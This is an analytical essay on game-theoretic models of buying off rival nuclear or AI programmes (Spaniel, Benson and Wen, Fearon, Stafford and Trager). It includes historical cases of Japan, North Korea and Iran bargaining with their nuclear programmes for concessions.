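Finally, the provider has to notice cheating. With a payment of 0.575 a year, the recipient gains only 0.25 by being honest, less than half of one year's payment. If it could build in secret and keep collecting the money, it would soon gain more by cheating. A payment of 1 a year is worth 10 in total and raises the gain from honesty to 4.5. So a provider with poor inspections may need to pay well above the minimum.

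### Why the two models disagree

Spaniel's basic result is that there is a bargain both sides prefer to one side building nuclear weapons. Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, a short summary of his argument, concludes that explaining the spread of nuclear weapons requires explaining why the bargaining failed. Bas and Coe offer one explanation for that failure.

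Spaniel's model differs most clearly from Bas and Coe's earlier one in what the provider can see. According to the Duck of Minerva post, Spaniel's model leaves out secret building for simplicity. A credible threat of war then stops the recipient from building, and no war occurs. In Bas and Coe's model, the provider sees the programme imperfectly, so the recipient may hope to finish before anyone stops it. The threat of war doesn't always deter the recipient, and war sometimes occurs.

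This also explains why the models seem to contradict each other about conflict. Spaniel's provider pays only when it can't credibly threaten preventive war, because a credible threat would secure the same restraint without payment. In Bas and Coe's theory, a deal is possible only if costly conflict would otherwise occur. Both can be right, because a deal is unnecessary if the threat always works but valuable if it often fails.

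The models also represent progress differently. In Spaniel's basic model, the important change is from having no weapons to having them, whereas in Bas and Coe's the programme moves through stages and the recipient can hope for a better deal at a later one.

The provider could offer 5.75 at the start to a recipient holding out for 5.5, but that deal would probably be hard to enforce. A recipient that accepts the early offer can keep building in secret. It faces sanctions if it is caught early, but if the provider catches it only when the programme is nearly finished, the provider may prefer to buy the programme instead of fighting over it. The recipient can then get the late deal after collecting the early payments, so the hope of a late deal weakens the punishment that was supposed to protect the early one.

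So a generous early offer can work if the provider would discover cheating while the programme was still weak, but it is much less likely to work if the provider would find out only near the end. AI seems closer to Bas and Coe's model in this respect, because capability grows in stages and much of the work is easy to hide. But if a recipient can't get far without a large, visible purchase of chips, the provider may have enough warning for Spaniel's kind of deal.

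### Getting paid for a programme that may not exist

The three-level example assumes that the provider knows the recipient's level. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) examines what happens when the provider can't tell whether the recipient has built anything.

The recipient is either "motivated", meaning it values nuclear weapons and would be dangerous with them, or "normal", meaning it gains nothing from keeping them and would threaten nobody. The recipient secretly decides whether to arm. The provider doesn't know which kind of state it faces or whether that state has armed. It can attack or offer a payment in exchange for disarmament and outside inspection.

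Benson and Wen found that always arming to extort a payment is not a stable strategy. If the state knew that the provider would pay, it could save the cost of arming and collect the same payment by letting the inspectors in. But if the provider knew that the state hadn't armed, it would offer nothing, so payments make sense only if the provider is unsure whether the state has armed.

As an example using their formulas, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the state is motivated. Weapons are worth 4 to a motivated state and cost 1 to build, and the provider loses 10 if such a state keeps them. The provider would lose more than 4 by attacking, so it prefers not to fight. In one stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. The provider offers 4 three times out of four, and a motivated state arms half the time.

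Neither side can do better. A motivated state that arms spends 1 on weapons, then either keeps them, which is worth 4 to it, or sells them for 4, so it ends up with 3. If it doesn't arm, it has a 75 percent chance of receiving 4, which is also worth 3 on average. If the provider doesn't pay, it has a 40 percent chance of losing 10, which is an average loss of 4, the same as the payment.

In this outcome, 60 percent of the payments go to states that haven't built anything. If the provider's potential loss were 20 instead of 10, a motivated state would arm only a quarter of the time, and 80 percent of the payments would go to unarmed states. A provider with more to lose will pay on weaker suspicion, so the state can arm less often and still get paid.

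Waiting for a better offer, like bluffing, wastes the provider's money but is less dangerous than actually building AI, as long as nobody who suspects the state of building it responds by attacking or racing.

Benson and Wen's model has another outcome, in which the state arms because it expects an attack, and the provider attacks because it expects the state to be armed. In Spaniel's model, the threat of attack discourages building because the attack would come before the weapons were ready. In Benson and Wen's, the threat gives the state a reason to build, because the state has already armed by the time the provider decides whether to attack, and the weapons help it in the war.

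Their later paper, *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012), compares a world of secret programmes with one in which outsiders can verify what a state has built. A state without weapons can deter others by keeping them in doubt, but the paper finds that this is best for both sides only under limited conditions. In other circumstances, ambiguity leads to arming and conflict.

### How long the deal will last

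Spaniel's deal works because both sides expect to keep dealing with each other, but that expectation can also make it harder for them to reach a deal.

James Fearon explained why in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Earlier writers had argued that states cooperate more easily if they care about the future, because a state that cheats today will suffer for it later. Fearon pointed out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. Many possible agreements are usually better for both sides than no agreement, but the two sides disagree about which is best. Each can hold out, hoping the other will give way first, and neither knows the least the other would accept.

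He modelled this in two phases. The states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then repeatedly decide whether to keep to it. A long future makes a deal easier to keep, because there is more cooperation to lose by cheating, but harder to reach, because the states will have to live with the terms for longer.

Suppose a provider offers 0.5 a year, and the recipient thinks it could get 0.6 by holding out for one more year. Holding out costs it one payment of 0.5 and then gains it 0.1 a year. Leaving interest aside, this is worthwhile only if the deal then lasts more than five years. So a provider that offers a permanent deal to discourage cheating also gives the recipient more reason to hold out for a higher price, and the programme continues in the meantime.

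Even a recipient that cares about the future has to account for the time it takes to climb, which the three-level example has so far left out. Suppose the recipient spends its 9 now but has to wait two years for the 14.5. At 10 percent interest, that payment is worth about 12 today, so climbing and selling nets only about 3, and the recipient would do better to accept 4 at once. A government that needs money soon, or expects to lose office, is even less likely to wait.

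Fearon also distinguished bargaining over a new agreement from attempts to renegotiate an old one, in which one side threatens to stop cooperating unless the terms improve. An AI buyout could easily lead to renegotiation. If better algorithms or cheaper chips lowered the climbing cost from 9 to 7, the recipient could make 7.5 by climbing and selling. A yearly payment worth 5.75 would no longer be enough, and the recipient could demand a rise even though it had kept its promise and built nothing.

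## Being close enough behind to be worth paying

In the three-level example, the provider had a reason to pay even at level 0, because the programme already caused it a loss of 6. But many real programmes are so far behind that the leading power loses little by ignoring them. Patience doesn't help a state with such a programme if it will never receive an offer.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models an AI race in which the distance between the two sides determines whether they can make a deal. The leader (the provider) offers technology to the laggard (the recipient), much as nuclear powers have offered civilian nuclear help to states that give up the bomb.

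### A race between a leader and a laggard

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and has a fixed chance of producing a discovery. It can also cause an accident that hurts both states.

A discovery brings benefits straight away. If both states have it, they split its value equally, but if only the leader has it, the leader gets the full value.

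Further research eventually leads to transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows how many discoveries this will take, and each discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the last one needed. The race ends when one state gets there, and in every later period that state receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

At the end of each period, the leader can share discoveries that the laggard lacks. These carry no accident risk for the laggard because the leader has already tried them.

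This makes a deal possible. The laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader doesn't have to share anything when it reaches transformative AI. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, both race permanently from then on. Game theorists call this kind of punishment a grim trigger.

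The laggard keeps its promise to avoid losing the free technology, and the leader keeps its own because the laggard never falls further behind and could still rejoin the race.

### Why the deal works at a gap of two

In the paper's main numerical example, research produces a discovery in 40 percent of periods. One frontier discovery in ten leads to transformative AI, so a leader researching alone needs 25 periods on average. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and each state's research causes expected accident losses of 0.25 per period to both sides. The payoff per period is 1 for winning the race and −4 for losing it. Both states value a payoff next period at 95 percent of the same payoff today.

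Stafford and Trager plotted how much each side gains by cooperating instead of triggering a race. The numbers in this table follow from the rules of their model.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's gain from cooperating | Leader's gain from cooperating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | 3.1 | Race, because the laggard refuses |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | Deal |
| 3 | 5.8 | −0.5 | Race, because the leader won't share |
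| 4 | 7.8 | −1.2 | Race, because the leader won't share |

When the leader hands over a discovery, it loses half of the 0.9 it was getting from that discovery each period. Losing 0.45 in every future period is equivalent to losing 8.55 today. In return, the laggard stays out of the race, so there are fewer accidents and the leader cannot lose. That is worth about 9.3 to the leader at a gap of 2, but only about 8.1 at a gap of 3, because a laggard that far behind is unlikely to win anyway.

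A laggard that stops research saves 1.25 per period in costs and accidents, and the leader's older discoveries replace most of those the laggard would have made. But the laggard also gives up its chance of winning, which at a gap of 1 is worth more than the deal.

A deal also requires high stakes. If the harm from losing the race were 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader would never share because it would have so little to fear.

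Lowering the stakes for the laggard alone would help. Suppose the leader could credibly promise not to abuse its victory, so that the laggard would lose 1 if defeated, while the leader still feared losing 4. The laggard would then accept the deal at a gap of 1 as well as 2. Patell and Guest studied how a leading state might make such a promise believable, for example by limiting its own options or taking on burdens that only a restrained state would accept.

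### When distance alone prevents a race

A laggard with no hope of winning may still do research for the everyday benefits. In the main example, a period of research costs the laggard 1.25 and brings an average of 3.4 in future benefits, so it continues however far behind it is. If each discovery were worth 0.3 instead of 0.9, the same research would bring only 1.1, less than it costs, and a laggard that was far enough behind would give up without being paid.

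A large gap can also lead to a deal if accidents are harmful enough. The leader then keeps sharing even with a laggard that has no hope of catching up, to prevent the accidents the laggard's research would cause.

The main example lies between these cases. The everyday benefits are high enough to keep a distant laggard in the race, and accidents aren't harmful enough to make the leader share with it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. If the everyday benefits are higher still, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

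A provider that mainly fears losing its lead has little reason to pay states that are far behind, but one that fears a leaked model or an engineered pathogen may have good reason to. In that case, those states don't need to catch up to get an offer.

### Catching up in order to get an offer

Stafford and Trager take the starting gap as given and don't discuss a laggard narrowing it to get an offer, but their results suggest that this could happen. In their main example, a laggard four discoveries behind gets nothing from the leader, but both sides would want a deal if it came within two.

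The prospect of a deal wouldn't make this particular laggard speed up, because it does research however far behind it is, and the model has no option beyond that. It resembles the state that would build at full speed with or without a deal.

The prospect matters more to a laggard that might give up. Suppose again that each discovery is worth 0.3, with the other numbers unchanged. A deal is still possible only at a gap of 2. At gaps of 3, 4 and 5 the two sides race, and at 6 the laggard gives up. But if the laggard expects the leader to offer the deal if the gap falls to 2, it gives up at 7 instead of 6.

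The effect is small because a laggard six discoveries behind will rarely get within two. It would be larger if the laggard could spend more to move faster, as a real government can.

Catching up may also change how the laggard uses technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A payment that encouraged it to catch up could remove that restraint.

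A laggard that comes too close may no longer want the deal it was working towards. In the main example, it would rather try to win when the gap is 1. A government could therefore start developing AI in order to be paid to slow down, and end up in an unplanned race for the technology.

### What newer models add

Recent models of AI races deal more with gaps between competitors than with payments. The RAND model, set out in full in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), has two identical countries, so neither is behind.

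A laggard can also have a reason to catch up even if nobody pays it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

In one equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may race forever if safety is far behind, but if safety is closer, the leader pauses until the follower catches up. Both then advance only as fast as safety does. The follower has a reason to race because slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

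The leader rewards the follower here by holding back, which costs the leader profits but requires no payment. So an offer to hold back once a rival has caught up could also encourage the rival to go faster.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* doesn't include payments in its model, but it allows a rough estimate of how the price of a buyout changes with the gap between the leader and the laggard. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. In what the paper calls "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

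Suppose winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −2 to each side. Suppose also that the gap between the two sides is 0.3 on the paper's scale, which would give the laggard a 5 percent chance of winning if both paused. The paper's formulas imply that the laggard would need a payment of at least 0.05 to pause, and that the leader would gain 0.19 from that pause before paying for it. Splitting the joint gain equally gives a price of 0.12.

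If the gap is 0.2 instead, the laggard needs at least 0.09, the leader gains 0.37, and the price is 0.23. A laggard that narrowed the gap by a third would nearly double the payment it receives, though it would also have to pay for catching up. This is the same incentive as in the three-level example.

None of these models measures the gap in a way a government could easily apply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and warns that states' incentives may be sensitive to the size of the gap. Nobody knows whether seven months corresponds to one, two or five of Stafford and Trager's discoveries, so a Chinese government that expected an offer couldn't be sure whether to speed up, stay where it was or even slow down.

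### Why the leader might stop paying cash

Stafford and Trager also examined a version in which the leader pays with money. The laggard again stops its research, but now it learns nothing from the leader. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap grows.

As the gap grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and won't pay as much to prevent one. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would give up anyway, and the leader can stop paying without starting a race.

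The laggard can foresee that the payments will end, so it does better to break the deal shortly before then, while it can still compete. The leader expects this, so it stops paying a little earlier, which gives the laggard a reason to break the deal earlier still. The same reasoning can extend back to the first payment, and then the two sides never make the deal.

The yearly payments in the previous section avoided this problem only because the recipient's threat to build did not weaken. Suppose instead that the provider's own progress meant it would lose 9 from a level-2 programme rather than 20. The programme would still be worth 9 to the recipient, so there would be no joint gain to split. The recipient would have to spend 9 to build something it could sell for 9, and the provider could safely stop its yearly payments.

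Stafford and Trager found cases in the model where both cash and technology work as payment, and others where only cash does. Only technology works when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off, because the laggard knows that the gap will soon be too wide for cash payments to continue. If discoveries are slow, cash payments may last long enough to make stopping worthwhile.

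AI in 2026 seems closer to the case where discoveries come quickly. It is much less clear whether transformative AI is far off, and if it is close, the argument for paying in technology is weaker.

Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could let the laggard use a technology without revealing how it works, for example through an online service. They didn't model this, but it probably has the same weakness as cash. If the laggard depends on the leader's models and learns little from them, it becomes less able to compete and can't do much if the leader cuts it off.

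Knowledge is harder to share in practice than in the model, because nobody can count real discoveries so neatly. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. They also found that sharing can sometimes work even if one side can't monitor the other at all.

An offer of knowledge is worth less to the follower if it would get that knowledge anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that learns from the leader without any deal, through the ordinary spread of ideas. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind, and 81 percent of its progress initially comes from this spread. A leader whose ideas spread this easily has little left to offer unless it first becomes more secretive.

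### Rewards that raise the next demand

Paying in technology keeps the laggard strong enough to hold the leader to its promise. But a stronger laggard can also ask for more.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem as two states bargaining over land. In each round, one state demands a new division and the other accepts it or goes to war. Land is useful in war, so a state that gives some up is in a weaker position in later rounds. The state that gains land can't commit not to demand more.

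Fearon found that the two states can still avoid war if strength shifts gradually as land changes hands. The state making demands takes a piece of land small enough that its neighbour would rather give it up than fight, and then it may ask for another.

How much the state can take depends on how much strength each slice of land adds. Suppose it has 60 percent of the land, and a war would cost its neighbour the equivalent of 5 percent. If the state would have a 55 percent chance of winning, its demands stop there, because the neighbour could expect a war to leave it with the equivalent of 40 percent, and would fight rather than accept less. If the same land gave the state a 69 percent chance, it could demand more. If further land kept adding strength this quickly, it would eventually take everything.

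War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in the recipient's strength. Fearon's example is land on the far side of a river or mountain range. The state that holds it may fight to keep it, because without it that state could no longer resist the next demand.

A state can use chips, model weights and technical knowledge to become stronger, just as it can use land. In the previous section, when the cost of climbing fell from 9 to 7, the recipient could demand a larger yearly payment. Paying in chips could itself cause that fall. A model that took the recipient past some military threshold would be like the land across the river. The provider would be wise to withhold it, even if that meant giving up the deal.

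Stafford and Trager's deal largely avoids this problem because the leader shares one discovery for each new one it makes. The laggard knows more every year but gets no closer to the leader, so in Fearon's terms the division of strength does not change. If the leader shared more, the laggard could soon demand better terms or decide to race. If the leader shared less, it could eventually stop sharing altogether.

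Keeping the gap constant is harder than it sounds, because the follower's strength depends on more than its knowledge. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But the supply of computing power keeps growing during a pause, and after two years the follower could close the same gap in 5.7 months. It would be a greater threat without having learned anything new, and could reasonably ask for a higher price.

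Paying in chips could make this worse. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader from the start, it would need only 4.4 months instead of 12. The payment could therefore make the recipient much more expensive to pay next time, even if it left the gap in knowledge unchanged.

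## Nuclear programmes used to win concessions

Most of the models so far rely on the assumption that a recipient with a stronger programme can get more for giving it up. Nuclear diplomacy is a good test of this, because states have traded nuclear restraint for money, weapons, territory and sanctions relief since the 1960s. In 1975 the CIA already predicted that more states would exploit being just short of having a nuclear bomb.

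In his doctoral dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), Tristan Volpe found that a state's bargaining power grows as its nuclear programme advances, but only up to a point. A state that builds past that point tends to get less for stopping, because other governments find it harder to believe that it will stop.

### What counts as bargaining with a nuclear programme

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state can enrich uranium in centrifuges, or produce plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Both methods are difficult, and only a few dozen states have ever built the facilities. Having them greatly increases a state's latency, meaning how quickly it could build a weapon with the technology it has.

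Volpe lists seven cases, counting a state if it explicitly linked its demands to the future of its nuclear programme and could already enrich uranium or reprocess fuel.

| State | What it asked for | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Military aid and other favours within NATO, in the 1950s and 1960s | A small reprocessing plant by 1966 |
| West Germany | Concessions from Moscow, and some from Washington, for signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Enrichment from 1969, a pilot reprocessing plant from 1971 |
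| Japan | The return of Okinawa and other islands | Successful laboratory separation, and a reprocessing plant under construction from 1964 |
| Pakistan | More military aid from the Carter and Reagan administrations | Enrichment from 1978 |
| North Korea | Energy, reactors and political concessions, from 1993 | A large reprocessing plant by 1991 |
| Libya | An end to sanctions and normal relations, in 2003 | A few sets of centrifuges, later packed in boxes |
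| Iran | Relief from sanctions and changes in Western policy, from 2003 | Centrifuge tests in the late 1990s, enrichment from 2006 |

He applies the technical test generously, since Japan's plant was unfinished and Iran began enriching three years after it began bargaining. The criteria still exclude some well-known programmes. Iraq could make small amounts of weapons-usable material by 1987, but Saddam Hussein wanted the bomb itself and never offered to trade. The United States gave Argentina and Brazil incentives to accept international rules, but neither country had made a threat.

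### Why bargaining power peaks early

A state that wants concessions in return for restraint has to convince other governments that it will build a bomb if they refuse and that it won't if they agree. Technical progress makes the threat more believable, but it also makes the promise harder to believe, because a state that could finish a bomb very quickly might break its word before anyone could respond. So those governments ask for deeper cuts, more intrusive inspections and perhaps a third country to guarantee the deal.

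The programme also gains supporters at home. Scientists want to keep their budgets, politicians gain influence by running it, and military officers expect it to produce a weapon. Staff get better at the work, and each new plant makes the others more useful. A leader who wants to trade the programme for concessions may eventually find that too many powerful people depend on it.

Volpe concluded that the best time to bargain is when a state has just mastered enrichment or reprocessing but has not yet made enough material for a bomb. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) calls this the "Goldilocks zone". It differs from Stafford and Trager's Goldilocks effect, which is about the gap between two rivals.

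Volpe sorted past negotiations by how advanced the programme was and how firmly the state promised to stop. Italy, West Germany, Japan, Libya and North Korea (in 1994) all won concessions with modest programmes and firm promises. Talks stalled when both the programme and the promise were weak, as with Japan in 1964, North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2005. North Korea in 2006 and Iran in 2009 had advanced programmes but made weak promises, and they got sanctions. Only Iran in 2013 combined an advanced programme with a firm promise. Bas and Coe expected late deals to be generous, but Volpe described Iran as sacrificing a lot for modest rewards.

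The three-level example illustrates how this changes the incentive to build. The recipient ended with 4 if it sold at level 0, 4.5 at level 1 and 5.5 at level 2, so it climbed to level 2. Now suppose the provider always believes a promise made at level 1 but has a 30 percent chance of rejecting one made at level 2. If the recipient can't sell at level 2, it ends with 0, because its programme is worth 9 and cost 9 to build. Climbing to level 2 now yields 3.85 on average, so the recipient does better to sell at level 1. It would climb to level 2 only if the chance of a deal there were above about 82 percent.

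But the recipient still has a reason to climb to level 1. The reason is stronger if the provider doesn't take a level-0 programme seriously and offers nothing for it, because the recipient then gets only 2 by staying at level 0. So if Volpe is right, more capability does not always win larger concessions, but a state below the best bargaining point may still hurry to reach it.

That point is hard to locate in AI. Making fissile material is a fairly clear threshold, and outsiders can often tell when a state is about to cross it. AI capability has no equally obvious threshold. The political attachment Volpe describes could also be weaker in AI. He noted that nuclear weapons don't become obsolete the way conventional weapons do, so a government can keep investing for decades and still expect the same prize. Chips and models become outdated within a few years, which might make a government more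 willing to sell them before they lose their value.

### South Korea threatens too early

In the early 1970s South Korea tried to stop the withdrawal of American troops by signing contracts with France for a reactor and a reprocessing plant. It could not yet produce any fissile material, but Washington responded in 1975 by threatening the entire security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the French contract.

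South Korea comes closer than most of the examples in *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) to acquiring nuclear technology in order to bargain with it. The paper says that South Korea sought plutonium to keep US troops in the country, but President Park Chung-hee also hinted that he wanted the capacity to make nuclear weapons. A state that is losing its protector could use the same plant either to build a bomb as a replacement or to make a threat that brings the protector back.

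South Korea's attempt failed because the United States could stop the programme more easily than it could pay South Korea to give it up. South Korea depended on American protection and on a French supplier. Programmes at this stage are also easy to attack, as Israel showed by bombing reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A state that wants to be paid to give up its programme therefore has to get through a period when other states would rather punish it than pay.

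### Japan sells a promise

Japan had little fuel of its own and wanted plutonium to generate electricity. In 1956 its Atomic Energy Commission proposed breeder reactors, which were supposed to make more nuclear fuel than they used. The United States, Britain and other suppliers readily helped.

Japan also wanted the United States to return islands including Okinawa, which had an important American base. It had negotiated for them in 1951 and 1957 without success. Volpe argues that an early nuclear threat in 1957 failed because Japan had so little technology at the time.

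By 1964 Japan had more to bargain with. China tested its first bomb that October, and in December Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately told the American ambassador that Japan could easily build nuclear weapons and that the public would have to be educated to accept them.

At a meeting in Washington in January 1965, Sato said he was worried about the Chinese bomb, and President Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan with nuclear weapons. Sato then asked for the islands. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked how the Chinese test had affected Japanese views of the alliance and the Okinawa bases, Sato said it might be argued that Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. He quickly added that this was not his government's policy.

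American officials were already worried by June 1965, when they estimated that Japan could test a bomb as early as 1971 without breaking its existing agreements, and could then make between ten and thirty weapons a year. They decided to strengthen the alliance, which meant settling the dispute over the islands, and to bring Japan into the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan rejected a draft of the treaty in 1966 and kept negotiating. In November 1969 Sato secured the return of Okinawa in exchange for joining the treaty. Japan signed it in 1970 and ratified it in 1976.

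On Volpe's account, Japan's need for energy drove the programme, and Sato used the programme for bargaining once it existed. He held out for larger concessions by talking about what Japan might do and by delaying a commitment that Japan had good reason to make anyway. He did this without speeding up the programme. Japan didn't have to dismantle anything, and it kept its plutonium programme under inspection and expanded it after the deal.

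The evidence that Sato's hints won the islands could be stronger. Volpe's criteria require an explicit link, but Sato connected the islands to the bomb so faintly that Rusk had to ask about it. The delay also had ordinary causes, as the nuclear industry disliked the cost of inspections and domestic politics held up ratification for a year. Washington had reason to keep a valuable ally happy whatever Sato said about nuclear weapons.

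### North Korea sells a freeze

North Korea had wanted nuclear weapons for decades before it offered to trade any part of its programme for concessions. It began training scientists with Soviet help in the 1950s and 1960s, and it paid for much of its programme while Moscow was subsidising its economy. The subsidies ended in 1991, and energy imports fell 75 percent from the previous year. That year, a large reprocessing plant at Yongbyon was nearly ready. Volpe argues that the government turned to blackmail because it needed fuel and other goods to keep the army and the political elite loyal.

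In 1992 North Korea told international inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors found signs that it had separated plutonium four times, which suggested that it might be hiding enough for a bomb. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 90 days.

Talks with the United States began that June. The chief North Korean delegate, Kang Sok Ju, asked for energy aid and modern reactors, and offered to commit to never making nuclear weapons if the United States stopped threatening his country. His American counterpart, Robert Gallucci, indicated that energy aid and perhaps reactors were possible in return for a credible promise. Neither side would go first, and the talks stalled for most of a year.

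Then North Korea sped up. In March 1994 inspectors discovered that it had quietly been expanding its capacity to recover plutonium. In May it began unloading spent fuel from its reactor. It used two machines instead of the one inspectors had expected, so the work went twice as fast as they had predicted. President Clinton considered air strikes. The American commander in Korea told him that a full-scale attack could succeed, but would cause a million casualties and cost a trillion dollars. Former president Jimmy Carter then visited the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, and the talks resumed.

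The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze Yongbyon, seal the reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle it, send its spent fuel abroad, stop building two larger reactors and stay in the treaty. The United States agreed to provide:

- heavy fuel oil worth $50 million a year
- modern reactors worth $4 billion, of a type less useful for making weapons
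- fewer economic and political barriers
- a formal assurance that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons

The American negotiators split the deal into small steps, with North Korea going first. The first oil would arrive only after inspectors confirmed that the declared nuclear work had stopped, and the larger benefits would come years later.

North Korea wanted most of this programme for its own sake, but the burst of activity in 1994 looks more like an attempt to speed up in order to win a deal. In their history of the crisis, Gallucci and two other American officials, Joel Wit and Daniel Poneman, suspected that North Korea had let the inspectors see its expanded capacity in order to gain leverage. But unloading the fuel was also a necessary step towards a bomb, so a government that meant to build one would have done it anyway.

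Speeding up its nuclear programme may not have won North Korea larger concessions. Gallucci had already mentioned energy and reactors in June 1993, long before North Korea removed the reactor fuel, so the crisis may have affected the timing of Washington's concessions more than their size. Volpe argues that brinkmanship failed and that North Korea succeeded only when it made a believable promise. But the promise came at the end of a crisis that the brinkmanship had created, and nobody can tell from this one case whether Washington would have signed without that crisis.

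The deal also left North Korea with a bargaining chip. It didn't have to dismantle its plants until near the end, after it had received the reactors and most of the oil. As the critic Victor Gilinsky pointed out in 1997, North Korea could keep threatening to restart them. The oil would also matter less to the government once it recovered from the shock of losing Soviet aid. The American side accepted these weaknesses because the alternatives looked worse, and because even a broken deal would have frozen the known plutonium programme for a few years.

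### Paying to look inside a mountain

North Korea also sought payment for ending its missile sales. In 1993 Israel agreed to a package worth about $1 billion to stop North Korean missile sales to the Middle East, but the United States persuaded Israel to shelve the deal. By the late 1990s North Korea was offering the United States a similar deal.

In August 1998 the Clinton administration became alarmed about a site at Kumchang-ri, where satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountain. Officials feared North Korea intended to put a reactor and a reprocessing plant inside. At the end of the month, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket much more advanced than American intelligence had expected.

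North Korea demanded $500 million a year to stop exporting missiles and a large cash payment to let inspectors into Kumchang-ri. The United States refused to pay cash but sent an unusually large amount of food aid. In December North Korea dropped its demand for cash for access to the site and asked for more food instead, and the Americans agreed. They visited the site in May 1999, found no nuclear equipment and concluded that it was unsuitable for a reactor or a reprocessing plant.

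The United States had given North Korea food to find out whether there was a nuclear programme in the mountain, and there was none. Benson and Wen's model predicts payments like this when a provider is unsure whether a state has built anything. It is unknown whether North Korea dug the tunnels to attract a payment. If it did, the bluff got North Korea food but none of the cash it had asked for.

The missile talks went worse. In March 1999 North Korea doubled its price to $1 billion a year, and the United States again refused. The rocket had made the threat look more serious, but the United States was no more willing to pay cash.

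The nuclear deal broke down after 2002, when the United States confronted North Korea over a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea restarted its plutonium plants and tested a bomb in October 2006. In February 2007 American officials offered rewards in stages for disabling Yongbyon, but this time they wanted North Korea to give up much more before it received them. North Korea took some of the first steps and then abandoned the deal.

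This fits Volpe's claim that a more advanced programme is harder to trade for concessions. It also fits the simpler explanation that North Korea had always wanted the bomb and took whatever concessions it could get along the way. Volpe accepts that his theory is inadequate if that is true, though he suggests that some leaders may have wanted a deal but could not defy the people who had built their careers on the programme.

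### Iran waits and gets less

Iran began its programme in the 1980s and worked on it in secret. It took 17 years to get its first centrifuge plant running, compared with eight for Japan, which had foreign help. In August 2002 the world learned of the unfinished enrichment complex at Natanz, and Iran then faced the risk of sanctions or an attack.

Iran responded by negotiating. Hossein Mousavian, a former spokesman for its negotiators, later described the strategy as turning threats into opportunities by winning the greatest possible concessions in return for cooperation. In 2003 European governments offered Iran a security assurance to see whether it would freeze and give up its most sensitive technology. By 2005 those talks had stalled.

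Iran started enriching uranium in 2006, and by 2009 it could have quickly produced enough for a bomb. In October 2009 it accepted an American proposal to exchange some of its enriched uranium for reactor fuel, but it soon backed out because the Supreme Leader didn't want to give up the uranium. Iran then expanded enrichment, which Volpe saw as brinkmanship. The Obama administration concluded that Iran would not commit itself to a promise, and pushed for tougher sanctions.

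The two sides reached a temporary deal in November 2013, in the last of the three rounds of bargaining that Volpe examined. By then Iran had been through years of sanctions and a political change at home. Its programme was much stronger than in 2003, and Iran had to give up more to win relief from sanctions that the programme's expansion had helped cause.

If Iran had only wanted to trade its nuclear programme for concessions, it would probably have tried harder to reach a deal in 2003 or 2005. Volpe believes Iran wanted the option to build a bomb, but its leaders couldn't agree on how much to risk for it. Sometimes Iran built slowly and negotiated, and at other times it broke agreements and pressed ahead. That made its promises hard to believe, whatever the size of the programme.

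### Built to be sold, or wanted anyway

Volpe, quoting the political scientist Victor Cha, warns that states rarely seek nuclear technology "simply to accumulate negotiating chips". The technology is expensive, and the concessions are often worth less than what a state has spent on it or the security a bomb would provide.

The calculation is different for a state that already has a nuclear plant. North Korea had paid for its reactor years before it unloaded the fuel in 1994. The remaining work cost little compared with what it hoped to gain, although it risked a war. The nuclear record therefore offers little evidence that states build entire programmes to sell them, but more evidence that they speed up parts of a programme when a deal is near. Similarly, the prospect of an AI buyout might lead a government that already had an AI industry to rush a large training run before the talks, though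 it probably wouldn't persuade a government to found an industry.

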